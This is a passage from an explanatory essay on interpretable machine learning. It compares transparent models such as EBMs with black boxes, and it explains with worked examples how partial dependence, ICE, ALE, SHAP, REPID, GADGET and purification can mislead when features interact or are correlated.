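Another transparent model might have lost by less, because the EBM in this comparison had no heat maps for pairs of features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* gives the general reason for such gaps, which is that GAMs lose accuracy on datasets dominated by interactions among many features. Heat maps could recover much of any advantage on MIMIC-II that came from interactions between two features.

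The random forest is also one of the weaker black boxes in TabArena, where the EBM usually beats it. An average over many datasets is therefore not a reliable way to predict the result on any one of them.

### Why the comparisons disagree

In TabArena, EBMs match LightGBM at default settings, but LightGBM is clearly better when every model is tuned and ensembled. Many hospitals and lenders lack the time or expertise to run 200 configurations and combine them, so the comparison at default settings may be more relevant to them.

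Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. If a black box had an AUC of 0.851 and a GAM had 0.850 on each of 51 datasets, the black box would win every comparison and have a far higher Elo rating, but few doctors would notice the difference. Rankings can hide large differences too. A GAM that won narrowly on 30 datasets and lost badly on the other 21 would have the higher rating, although it would be the riskier choice.

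The choice of datasets also matters. TabArena leaves out those with fewer than 500 training records, and according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, GAMs compete best with neural networks on small datasets. TabArena also leaves out data that changes over time, although a lender always trains on past loans and predicts future ones. Nobody in the benchmark improves the features after seeing a first model, the way Rudin's team did with the manhole records.

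It would help if analysts could tell from a dataset's properties whether they need a black box. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of such properties, including the number of records and the redundancy between features, using the TabArena results. None was reliably associated with whether neural networks or tree-based models did better. One was associated with whether foundation models beat the other models, but using it to predict the winner on a new dataset worked no better than always picking the family that wins more often.

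Herre and colleagues didn't compare transparent models with black boxes, and they warn that 51 datasets may be too few to reveal stable patterns. Still, their results don't show an analyst which family of models to choose. The analyst has to train both kinds and measure the difference in accuracy, as Rudin's weaker proposal for regulation would require.

### Which transparent models are strong

A fair test requires a good transparent model, since a black box that beats a weak one proves little. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen transparent methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. The sixteen include some methods twice, once for each kind of outcome. They tested no black boxes, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

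For numerical outcomes, the EBM and symbolic regression did best. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, without assuming its form. IGANN and a version of polynomial regression came next, and linear models were near the bottom. A study that used linear regression as its only transparent model would therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by using transparent models.

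The results for yes-or-no outcomes were much closer. The EBM had a slight advantage, and only naive Bayes, a simple probability method, was clearly worse on most datasets. The results for logistic regression, single decision trees and the other methods overlapped heavily. Many high-stakes outcomes are yes-or-no, including death, default and reoffending, and Rudin expected many different models to predict them about equally well. These results fit that expectation but don't confirm it, because a black box could still have beaten all the transparent models.

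Billa and colleagues also restricted the methods to keep them readable, for example by limiting decision trees to six levels. They found that methods designed to produce especially small models took significantly longer to train, though extra computing time usually does much less harm than a wrong prediction.

### Ten features for a credit score

Some researchers use a black box to help build a transparent model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, did this with loans from Lending Club, a former peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on those issued from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. Their method has four steps.

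1. Train an accurate black box, here XGBoost, on all 87 features.
2. Use SHAP to rank the features by how much they contribute to its predictions.
3. Train a transparent model, such as an EBM, on only the top few.
4. Revise the selection after checking for interactions and correlations and consulting experts, then train again.

Performance improved little beyond ten features, so a lender could use an EBM with ten curves. The EBM did at least as well as XGBoost throughout. With all the features, its AUC was 0.6744, against 0.6687 for XGBoost and 0.6653 for logistic regression. With the top 20 features, the EBM's AUC was 0.6720.

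Schwartz and colleagues also tried adding up to nine heat maps. These improved the F1 score, which balances missed defaults against false alarms, by at most 0.4%. On this data, even the interactions that an EBM can represent hardly justified the extra plots.

The study is less convincing as evidence that EBMs match the best black boxes. The researchers say they didn't extensively optimise the initial models, and in TabArena tuning helps boosted trees much more than EBMs. The prediction task also leaves little room for any model to outperform the others. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, XGBoost ranks only about three more correctly than logistic regression.

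The black box may not have been needed either. Schwartz and colleagues list the top ten features for each model, and the EBM's list contains the same ten as the SHAP ranking, in a slightly different order. Logistic regression's list includes nine of them. XGBoost's advantage was that it produced the ranking fastest. The method would be more useful on data where a black box finds an important feature that simpler models miss.

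The hybrid avoids Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanation. SHAP affects which features go into the EBM but isn't used to explain decisions to borrowers. If SHAP ranks the features badly, the EBM may predict less well, but its plots still show exactly how it scores each applicant.

### Beyond tables

Nearly all of this evidence comes from data in tables. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published a test of the same claim for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Just before choosing each word or part of a word, the model passes its calculation through a layer of concepts that people can understand, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each candidate word is the sum of contributions from these concepts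 and a remainder for anything they don't cover.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, the company trained models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues report a small loss in performance that didn't grow with model size. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

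The final sum resembles a GAM, but a large neural network still calculates how strongly each concept is present, and nobody can check that step by reading a curve. The 10% is also hard to interpret, because the other models had more computation and also lacked a concept layer. The controlled experiments are better evidence, though they come from the company that makes the model and still show a small loss of accuracy. Even if others confirm them, they only measure the accuracy lost by making the last step of a language model readable, which is a much weaker kind of transparency than an EBM offers for a table of patient data.

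## What an averaged curve hides when features interact

When a black box predicts better than a well-fitted GAM with only single-feature curves, the extra accuracy comes from interactions. A curve of the black box's predictions against one feature averages over that feature's interactions, so it can hide the effects that made the black box more accurate. In the worst case, opposite effects cancel and the curve is flat.

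### A flat curve for a feature that matters

Take the model

f = x1·x2

where x1 runs evenly from −3 to 3, and x2 is +1 for half of the records and −1 for the other half, whatever x1 is. For example, x1 could be the difference between a patient's dose of a drug and the usual dose, and x2 could show whether the drug harms or helps that type of patient. The prediction depends on the dose for everybody.

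The partial dependence (PD) curve for x1 is nevertheless flat. At x1 = 3, half of the altered records have a prediction of 3 and half have a prediction of −3, so the average is 0, as it is at every other value. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is flat too. Moving x1 from 2 to 3 raises a record's prediction by 1 if x2 is +1 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is −1, so the average difference in each interval is 0. Both curves for x2 are also flat, because x1 averages 0. Anyone looking at all four curves would conclude that the model ignores both features.

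The ICE curves, which show one record each, don't cancel. Half rise with slope 1 and half fall with slope −1. SHAP values don't cancel for a single record either. For the record with x1 = 3 and x2 = +1, the prediction is 3, but the average prediction is 0 when only one feature or neither is known. The second feature in each ordering therefore gets the whole 3, and averaging over the two orderings gives each feature 1.5. For x1 = 3 and x2 = −1, each gets −1.5. The SHAP dependence plot for x1 shows two crossing lines, half as steep as the ICE curves. Smoothing the dots into one curve would produce a flat line again.

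A GAM without interactions also has flat curves when fitted to data from this formula. It predicts zero for everyone and explains none of the variation in the outcome, so anyone who tests it will see that something is missing. A black box that has learned the formula predicts perfectly, yet its PD curves are just as flat, and the curve for x1 would look the same if the model ignored x1.

A GAM's poor accuracy is harder to notice when the cancellation is only partial. Suppose x2 is +1 for 75% of the records. The GAM's curve for x1 and the PD curve then both have a slope of 0.5, although the true slope is 1 or −1 for every record. The GAM explains 25% of the variation, which could seem acceptable for a noisy outcome. An analyst would find out what it had missed only by comparing it with a more flexible model.

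### Depression treatments that seem equal

Goldstein and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a feature's slope was about 5 or −5 depending on the value of another feature. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 records. The PD curve suggested that the feature had no meaningful association with the predictions. They call this conclusion "plainly wrong" because a scatterplot of the raw data clearly shows the association.

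The same problem appeared in data from a clinical trial. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, and the model predicted how severe their depression would be after 15 weeks. The PD plot showed no difference between the treatments, so a clinician who saw only that plot would think the choice didn't matter. The ICE curves showed that switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients.

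With 37 background features and only 156 patients, these differences could have been an artifact of the flexible model. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues fitted an additive model, in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and generated artificial outcomes from it by randomly flipping the signs of its errors. They retrained the flexible model on the artificial outcomes and drew its ICE plot. They made 19 of these plots and mixed the real one in with them. If there were no interaction in the real data, a viewer would have only a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. It was easy to identify for the depression data, but the test is only convincing with viewers who haven't seen the real plot before. In the same test on a model of wine quality, viewers could easily have confused the real plot with an artificial one, so the evidence for an interaction there was weaker.

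### Individual curves and heat maps

The simplest remedy is to draw the ICE curves, and colouring them by a second feature can show why they differ. In a random forest that Goldstein and colleagues trained on Boston house prices, the PD curve for home age was nearly flat. When they coloured the ICE curves by number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall where homes had fewer.

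Colouring ICE curves by a second feature can reveal an interaction if the analyst guesses the right feature. Britton (2019) points out in *VINE* that ICE plots also become hard to read with many records, because the curves cover one another.

A two-feature PD plot is a heat map of the average prediction for each combination of the two features' values. For f = x1·x2, the heat map shows the whole model. The analyst must still know which pair to plot, and the pneumonia data has 1,035 pairs. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic can rank them. It measures the difference between the two-feature PD plot and the sum of the two single-feature PD curves, as a share of the two-feature plot's variance.

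Dividing by that variance makes the ranking unreliable. Suppose x1 and x2 are both +1 or −1 with equal chance. For the model x1·x2, the squared H-statistic is 1, because the single-feature curves are flat. For x1 + x2 + x1·x2, it is only 1/3, although the interaction is the same. In simulations for *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) also found that when the features had small effects of their own, the H-statistic was close to 1 for two interactions, even though one was twice as strong as the other.

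A heat map also averages over every feature it leaves out. If a third feature x3 is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the model is x1·x2·x3, the heat map for every pair is blank.

### Splitting the records into groups

Regional methods draw a separate curve for each group of similar records. Britton describes such curves as exceptions to a general rule, as when warm weather might increase bicycle rentals overall but make less difference on weekdays. Britton's method, VINE, clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then looks for a single split on one feature that roughly describes each cluster. Herbinger and colleagues object that the user has to choose the number of clusters and that the descriptions can overlap. In one of their tests, VINE produced three groups, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes.

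REPID searches directly for cuts on the features. To explain one feature, it works as follows.

1. Compute the ICE curve for every record, and subtract each curve's own average height from it.
2. Measure the spread of the curves. At each value of the feature, take the squared distance between each curve and the average curve, and add up these distances over all values and records.
3. Try every possible cut on every other feature. For each cut, divide the records into two groups and add up the spreads within the groups.
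4. Keep the cut that leaves the smallest total spread.
5. Repeat this inside each group until the groups are too small, the tree is too deep or another cut would help too little.
6. Draw one PD curve for each final group.

The subtraction in step 1 ensures that only interactions count. Without it, the algorithm would also separate parallel curves that differ only in height.

Suppose the analyst evaluates the curves for f = x1·x2 at x1 = −3, 0 and 3. Each record's curve has the values (−3, 0, 3) or (3, 0, −3), and the average curve is (0, 0, 0), so each record adds 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 to the spread. Splitting the records at x2 = 0 separates the rising curves from the falling ones. The spread drops to zero, and each group's PD curve is correct for all its members.

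Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a simulated outcome in which one feature had a slope of 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other features. The average slope was about 4, which was wrong for all four groups. REPID found both interacting features. The first split removed 83.5% of the spread, and the next two removed another 14%.

They also used REPID on a random forest that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. The PD curve for age fell until about 20 and then levelled off. REPID split the passengers by sex, class, fare and port of embarkation, which together removed 64% of the spread. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival dropped steeply from infancy until age 20 to 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, it was high at every age.

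### Bicycles and defendants

REPID finds groups for one feature at a time, so the groups for age may not match the groups for fare. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which adds up the spreads for several features and searches for cuts that reduce the total. It also works with SHAP and with ALE, where it measures how much the differences in prediction vary among the records in each interval.

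The user has to decide which features to include, and Herbinger and colleagues offer a test called PINT to help. It shuffles the outcomes to break any real relationship between them and the features, then retrains the model and measures the spread for each feature. After repeating this many times, the user keeps the features whose original spread is larger than chance would explain.

"Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions" applied GADGET to a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in a sharing scheme in 2011 and 2012. It used accumulated local effects (ALE) because some features were correlated. PINT, a test for interactions, selected only the hour and whether it was a working day. GADGET then split the data once, into working and non-working days, which removed 88% of the spread in the features' local effects. On working days, rentals peaked at rush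 hour and dropped around noon and in the afternoon, while on other days the pattern was the opposite. The hour's curve averaged over all days showed neither pattern correctly.

Temperature plausibly affects when people cycle, so Herbinger and colleagues then added it, although PINT had rejected it. GADGET split the working days by temperature and reduced the spread for the hour by a further 15%. A statistical filter can therefore exclude a feature that would improve the plots.

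For their second example, they trained a model to predict whether COMPAS rated 3,373 defendants in Broward County as high or low risk for violent reoffending. GADGET split the defendants into four groups, first by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. This removed 86% of the spread. Predicted risk fell quickly with age for defendants with few prior crimes and was low by 32. It fell slowly for those with more than four prior crimes.

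The plots for race and sex also changed. Across all defendants, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants, and for women than for men. These differences were small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger ones with many. They were larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few. An auditor who saw only the averages would have underestimated the differences for those last two groups.

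Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias, but the scale of the predictions could explain part of the pattern. Older defendants with few prior crimes have predicted risks near the bottom of the scale, and younger defendants with many have risks near the top, so race can't move either prediction far. A model that added the same amount to every African-American defendant's log-odds would also produce larger differences in the middle of the scale. The results also describe a surrogate model rather than COMPAS itself.

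### When grouping doesn't work

Regional plots work best when a few cuts separate records for which the feature has different effects. In f = x1·x2, one cut is enough because x2 has only two values. If x2 varied evenly between −1 and 1, a cut at zero would leave slopes between −1 and 0 in one group and between 0 and 1 in the other, removing 75% of the variance in slope. Four equal groups would remove 94%, but the reader would have four curves for one feature, each still an average of different slopes.

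Searching for one cut at a time can also fail to find any useful cut. In the model x1·x2·x3, half of the ICE curves for x1 rise and half fall. After a cut on x2 alone or x3 alone, each group still contains equal numbers of rising and falling curves. Separating them takes both cuts, but neither reduces the spread by itself, so the algorithm has no basis for making the first cut.

SHAP makes interactions among several features harder to find because it divides each interaction among the features involved. Herbinger and colleagues recommend recalculating the SHAP values within each new group, which takes more computing time. In one simulation with boosted trees, GADGET made the correct second round of cuts in about 90% of runs with recalculation and 10% without it.

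The number of plots can also become a problem. Herbinger and colleagues used GADGET on a spam filter with 57 features. They discarded the features that showed little sign of interaction, which left 12, and then divided the emails into five groups. This division removed 67% of the spread. They count this as a reduction from 57 plots to 12, but each plot has a curve for each group, so the 12 plots contain 60 curves.

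When the cuts remove nearly all the spread for every feature, the model is close to a small decision tree with a separate GAM for each final group. Rudin's argument against readable surrogates then applies again, since people could use the tree and its GAMs instead of the black box.

### One model, several sets of plots

As the heat map for age and cancer showed, a GAM with pairwise terms can be drawn in more than one way. For example, suppose two medical conditions, x1 and x2, are each present in half of the patients, independently of each other. If the model is x1·x2, it adds 1 to the score of patients who have both conditions and nothing to anyone else's. The plots could be two flat curves and a heat map with a 1 in one corner, or they could be the parts in this table.

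| Record (x1, x2) | Baseline | Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Heat map | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The predictions are the same. In a third version, each condition adds 1 through its own curve, and the heat map subtracts 1 from everyone who has at least one condition. A doctor might conclude from the first version that neither condition matters alone, and from the third that each is dangerous on its own. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to show that equivalent models can have contradictory plots.

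They propose choosing one version by purification, which NODE-GAM also uses. A heat map may contain only what the single-feature curves can't represent, so each of its rows and columns must average to zero. Their algorithm moves everything else out of the heat map.

1. Calculate the average of each row, subtract it from the row and add it to the curve for that feature.
2. Do the same for each column and the other feature's curve.
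3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Shift each curve so that it averages zero, and add the difference to the baseline.

In the heat map with a single 1, the row for x1 = 1 averages 0.5, which moves to the curve for x1. The columns then average −0.25 and 0.25, which move to the curve for x2. Step 4 then gives the version in the table.

### Purified curves depend on the patients

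The averages in this procedure depend on how combinations of feature values are weighted, so the same model can have different purified plots in different populations. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 90% at another have the second condition, still independently of the first. Going from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 raises the purified curve by 0.1 at the first hospital and by 0.9 at the second. Both hospitals use the same model, so patients with identical records get the same prediction at either one.

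These are also the amounts by which the PD curves rise. When features are independent, a purified curve is the PD curve shifted to average zero, so purification doesn't prevent cancellation. In the dose example, a GAM with a heat map would represent the model exactly, and its purified curve for x1 would be flat. The GAM's advantage is that the heat map is one of its standard plots, whereas an analyst with a black box has to know to draw it. But someone who reads only an EBM's single-feature curves can make the same mistake as someone who reads only PD curves.

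Lengerich and colleagues think the correct weights are the true frequencies of the combinations, but these are rarely known. They compared three estimates. One gives every combination equal weight, one uses the frequencies in the training data, and one combines the two. When they trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, purification and the choice of weights considerably changed the size of single-feature effects and occasionally reversed their direction.

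The problem also affects experiments on whether algorithms can detect interactions. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had planted genetic interactions in simulated data and concluded that random forests aren't good at learning them. The study's formulas looked as if they contained different kinds of interaction. After purification, one formula had no interaction and the rest had interactions of the same strength, but the single-feature effects were three times as large in some formulas as in others. Lengerich and colleagues think the results instead show that random forests more readily find interactions between features that also have strong effects of their own.

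How much purification changes a plot depends partly on how the model was trained. It usually changes an EBM, which fits its heat maps last, less than it changes boosted trees that fit everything at once. In a forerunner of the EBM, trained on intensive-care data, purification barely changed the curve for age. It significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions. At values near 50, the shape of that curve depended on which weights Lengerich and colleagues used.

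## What happens when features are correlated

A purified curve depends on how often each combination of feature values occurs. When features are correlated, some combinations never occur, but a partial dependence (PD) curve still includes the model's predictions for them. To find PD at age 10, an analyst sets everyone's age to 10, even for people who draw a pension. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model returns a prediction for each of these records, and PD gives it the same weight as a prediction for a real patient.

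### Predictions that no record can check

Training moves a model's predictions towards the recorded outcomes only for combinations of feature values that occur in the records. Predictions for other combinations, called extrapolations, depend on the type of model and on chance details of training.

When features are correlated, a PD curve can depend on predictions for many inputs that don't occur in the data. Suppose a dataset has 100 records and two features that are always equal, with a different value in each record. A PD curve for one feature, drawn at those 100 values, needs 10,000 predictions, and only 100 of them are for combinations that exist in the data.

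Interventional SHAP has the same problem, because it can combine one patient's age with another's employment status. Borgonovo and colleagues, who include Rudin, point out that PD combines values in the same way.

Unrealistic values can appear even when features are independent. Molnar and colleagues warn that much software calculates partial dependence (PD) at evenly spaced points. If incomes run from 20,000 to 100,000 but one person earns 5 million, 19 of 20 evenly spaced points are above 280,000, where there is only one record. They recommend using quantiles, which place more points where there are more records.

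Extrapolation is most harmful when a model relies on interactions. If the model is additive in the feature, PD still gives the correct curve, no matter how unrealistic the altered records are.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) still lists highly correlated inputs among the difficulties that explanation methods face in engineering. But engineers whose model imitates a simulator can often check the model's prediction for an unusual input by running the simulator on it. A hospital can't check a prediction for a combination of features that no patient has, such as being ten years old and retired.

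### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue against explaining black boxes by altering a feature and rerunning the model. They criticize PD and ICE curves, as well as permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when an analyst shuffles one feature's values. They conclude that these methods can greatly exaggerate the effects of correlated features.

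An earlier version of the paper, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), shows how this happens in a simulation where the outcome is x1 plus noise. A second feature, x2, is correlated with x1 but has no effect on the outcome.

Each tree in a random forest divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. Consider the point x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.1, which is far from any record. If a tree splits on x1, the rectangle around this point contains records in which both features are near 0.9, so the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. If it splits on x2, the rectangle contains records in which both are near 0.1, so the tree predicts about 0.1. When the features are nearly equal, splitting on either one separates the training records almost equally well, so some trees use x1 and others use x2. If half the trees used each, the forest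 would predict about 0.5. The PD curve for x2 would then rise although x2 has no effect on the outcome, and the curve for x1 would be too flat.

Neural networks failed differently. The researchers trained 100 networks on data of this kind, and predictions varied between networks much more away from the data than near it. An analyst normally has only one network, and its PD curve might look quite different after retraining. For both kinds of model, the ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could differ greatly from it elsewhere.

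These simulations are deliberately simple, and weaker correlations would cause less trouble. The researchers also used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features in real data. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values and reran the same forest, but as quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because other features carried much of the same information. The second ranking shows that a forest can do without temperature, not that the original forest ignored it.

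### Three models that agree on every record

Suppose a hospital stores the same test result in two columns, x1 and x2, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The models x1², x1·x2 and x2² give identical predictions for every record, so more data of the same kind could never show which formula is right.

Their PD curves for x1 differ. For x1², the PD at a value v is v², which reaches 1 at v = 1. For x1·x2, it is v times the average of x2, or 0.5·v, which reaches only 0.5. For x2², the curve is flat.

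Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the average slope at each value of a feature. For the model x1², the slope is 2·x1, which adds up to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1. For the model x1·x2, the slope in the x1 direction is x2. Because x2 equals x1 in every record, the average slope at each value is x1, which adds up to 0.5 over the same range. Before centring, the ALE curves of the two models therefore also reach 1 and 0.5.

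A third kind of plot shows the average prediction for the records that have a given value v of x1. This conditional average uses no altered records, so it involves no extrapolation. It equals v² for all three models and reaches 1 at x1 = 1. But the entire rise appears as an effect of x1 even when the model is x2², which doesn't use x1.

SHAP has two versions that differ in the same way. For the record (1,1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.33, which leaves 0.67 to divide between the features. For the model x1·x2, interventional SHAP breaks the link between the features, so the average prediction is 0.5 when only x1 is known. Revealing x1 adds 0.17 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.33. Conditional SHAP averages over records that share the known value. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets the whole 0.67, and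 each feature gets 0.33 when averaged over both orders. Conditional SHAP gives the same result for the other two models.

| Model | Rise in PD for x1 | Rise in ALE for x1 | Rise in conditional average | Interventional SHAP value of x1 | Conditional SHAP value of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| x1·x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| x2² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

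PD, ALE and interventional SHAP distinguish the three formulas, although the data gives no reason to prefer one. The conditional methods give the same answer for all three, so they can't show which columns the model uses. This matters if, for example, the hospital stops filling in the second column and the software enters zeros. The predictions of x1² don't change, while the other two models predict zero for everyone.

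Transparent models have the same difficulty. The functions x1² and x2² are both GAMs, and their shape plots contradict each other even though each plot is exact. Statisticians call this problem concurvity.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe interventional SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP, which they call observational, as true to the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the interventional version in almost all cases because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because evaluating a model on unrealistic records can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features.

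The main argument for the interventional version is that it always assigns zero to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues tested its usefulness on Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

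This test strongly favours the interventional version. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value is

weight × (applicant's value − average value)

which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore confirms a formula more than it shows what would help an applicant. Someone who wants a loan may also be unable to change one feature without changing others that depend on it.

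Zhu and Apley give a better practical reason for staying true to the model, which is that a correlation in the training data may not last. If someone later controls the two features separately, combinations that used to be impossible will occur, and the model's behaviour on them will matter. Molnar and colleagues also accept extrapolation when an analyst wants to know how sensitive a model is to inputs outside the data.

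Without such a reason, a plot's reliance on records that will never occur is a serious weakness. A model's owner can also make such plots look harmless.

Conditional SHAP is more useful for finding out what information a prediction reflects. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit and the other features less, because body mass index is correlated with them.

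An auditor could look for hidden bias by calculating a conditional SHAP value for race in a model that doesn't include race. A large value would show that the predictions vary with race, but it wouldn't show that the model uses race. ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary check of the correlations could find proxies for race.

Their second experiment concerned scientific discovery. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, so it tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP also gave credit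 to genes that the lasso had dropped.

But the researchers could get much the same benefit by choosing a different model. An elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, recovered more of the 40 than the lasso when they used interventional SHAP for both. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore choose a model that spreads weight across them, then use an explanation that describes that model correctly.

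Conditional SHAP is slow partly because it needs a second model to describe how the features depend on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) treats this extra estimation as the method's disadvantage and describes the debate about when to use each version as unresolved. Simply averaging over matching records doesn't work well. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose every patient has a unique value for each of 10 features. Any one value then identifies the patient, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit. Averaging over all the orders gives each feature exactly one tenth of the credit, whatever the model does.

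PD and interventional SHAP are designed to show what a model does with a feature, but their results may depend heavily on extrapolation. A conditional plot uses only realistic records, but it doesn't isolate that one feature's effect on the model.

### What ALE fixes

ALE is a compromise between the two. Like PD, it changes only the plotted feature, but it shifts each record's value only slightly. A feature that the model doesn't use gets a flat curve.

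In the model x1·x2, ALE also breaks down the prediction more accurately. For the record (1,1), the model predicts 1. The average prediction plus the centred ALE values for x1 and x2 is exactly 1, while the total with PD curves is 0.83.

Zhu and Apley found evidence for the approach using importance scores based on ALE. These scores ranked features much as permutation and SHAP scores did when a model extrapolated fairly well, and matched reasonable definitions of the right answer better than those scores when it extrapolated badly. Apley proposed ALE, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The result also concerns feature rankings, not the shapes of curves.

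The short steps reduce extrapolation but don't eliminate it. If two features are always equal, changing one even slightly produces a combination that never occurs. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore include ALE among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, but they also show that its altered records stay close to real ones. Narrower intervals bring them closer still, but leave fewer records in each interval, which makes the averages noisier.

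An ALE curve is also harder to interpret than it looks, because each part describes different records. For the model x1·x2, the ALE curve is 0.5·v², which bends upwards, while every ICE curve is a straight line, so no single record's prediction would follow the ALE curve if its x1 went from 0 to 1. Molnar and colleagues cite critics who object that ALE gives unintuitive curves for simple linear models with interactions.

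Another way to avoid unrealistic records is to fit a GAM to the black box's predictions for real records, an option that *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* recommends for plots. For the two equal features, however, x1², x2² and any weighted average of them would fit perfectly. An explainable boosting machine would give each feature about half of the effect, because its training divides credit between identical columns.

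### Three checks on a curve

An analyst should first look at where the data are. A histogram under the curve shows which values of the feature are common, but not which combinations of features occur. In the example with two equal features, the histogram for x1 is perfectly even, although nearly all the altered records are impossible. A scatterplot of the feature against each of its likely correlates would show the problem.

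With many features, the analyst can train a model to predict the plotted feature from all the others. If it can predict a patient's age to within five years, the data provide little evidence about how the black box should treat that patient at an age 30 years higher. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* suggests drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only over the values plausible for that record. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, the plausible range for one record, two standard deviations either way, is only 44% as wide as the whole population's. Averaging only the solid parts would be a mistake, because different parts of the averaged curve would come from different records, and changes due to x2 would appear to be effects of x1, as they do in the conditional average.

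The second check is to compare PD with ALE. *TWICE* (Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) uses both to examine boosted trees that predicted wages in Portugal, and reports that the well-known tendency of larger firms to pay more disappeared once the model took other characteristics of workers and firms into account. If PD and ALE differ clearly for a feature like firm size, the model probably has interactions involving it and correlated features, and the PD curve may depend on unrealistic records. If the curves agree, that danger is smaller, but agreement doesn't show that the data determine the curve, since PD and ALE agree exactly for both x1² and x2². A flat curve for firm size could mean that size has no effect of its own, or that the trees happened to use correlated features in its place.

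For permutation importance scores there is also a formal test, *TRIP* (2025), which detects scores that extrapolation has made unreliable.

The third check is to remove a correlated feature, retrain the model and redraw the curve. If the curve for the remaining feature changes a lot while accuracy stays the same, the two features can substitute for each other, and the original curve showed only one of several ways to divide the credit between them. Zhu and Apley object to retraining to explain a given model, because the result describes a new model and depends on how the analyst trains it. This objection matters less when the goal is to check how much the data constrain a curve.

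Removing an important feature can reduce accuracy only slightly if a correlated feature remains. Suppose a linear model has three features, each with a variance of 1. Features x1 and x2 each have a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, while x3 has a weight of 0.5 and is unrelated to either. Removing x1 and retraining increases the average squared error by only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because the retrained model can estimate most of x1's contribution from x2. Removing x3 increases the error by 0.25, despite its smaller weight. The 2019 paper therefore recommends removing correlated features together as well as separately. In this example, removing both x1 and x2 increases the error by 3.8.

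## Equally accurate models with different curves

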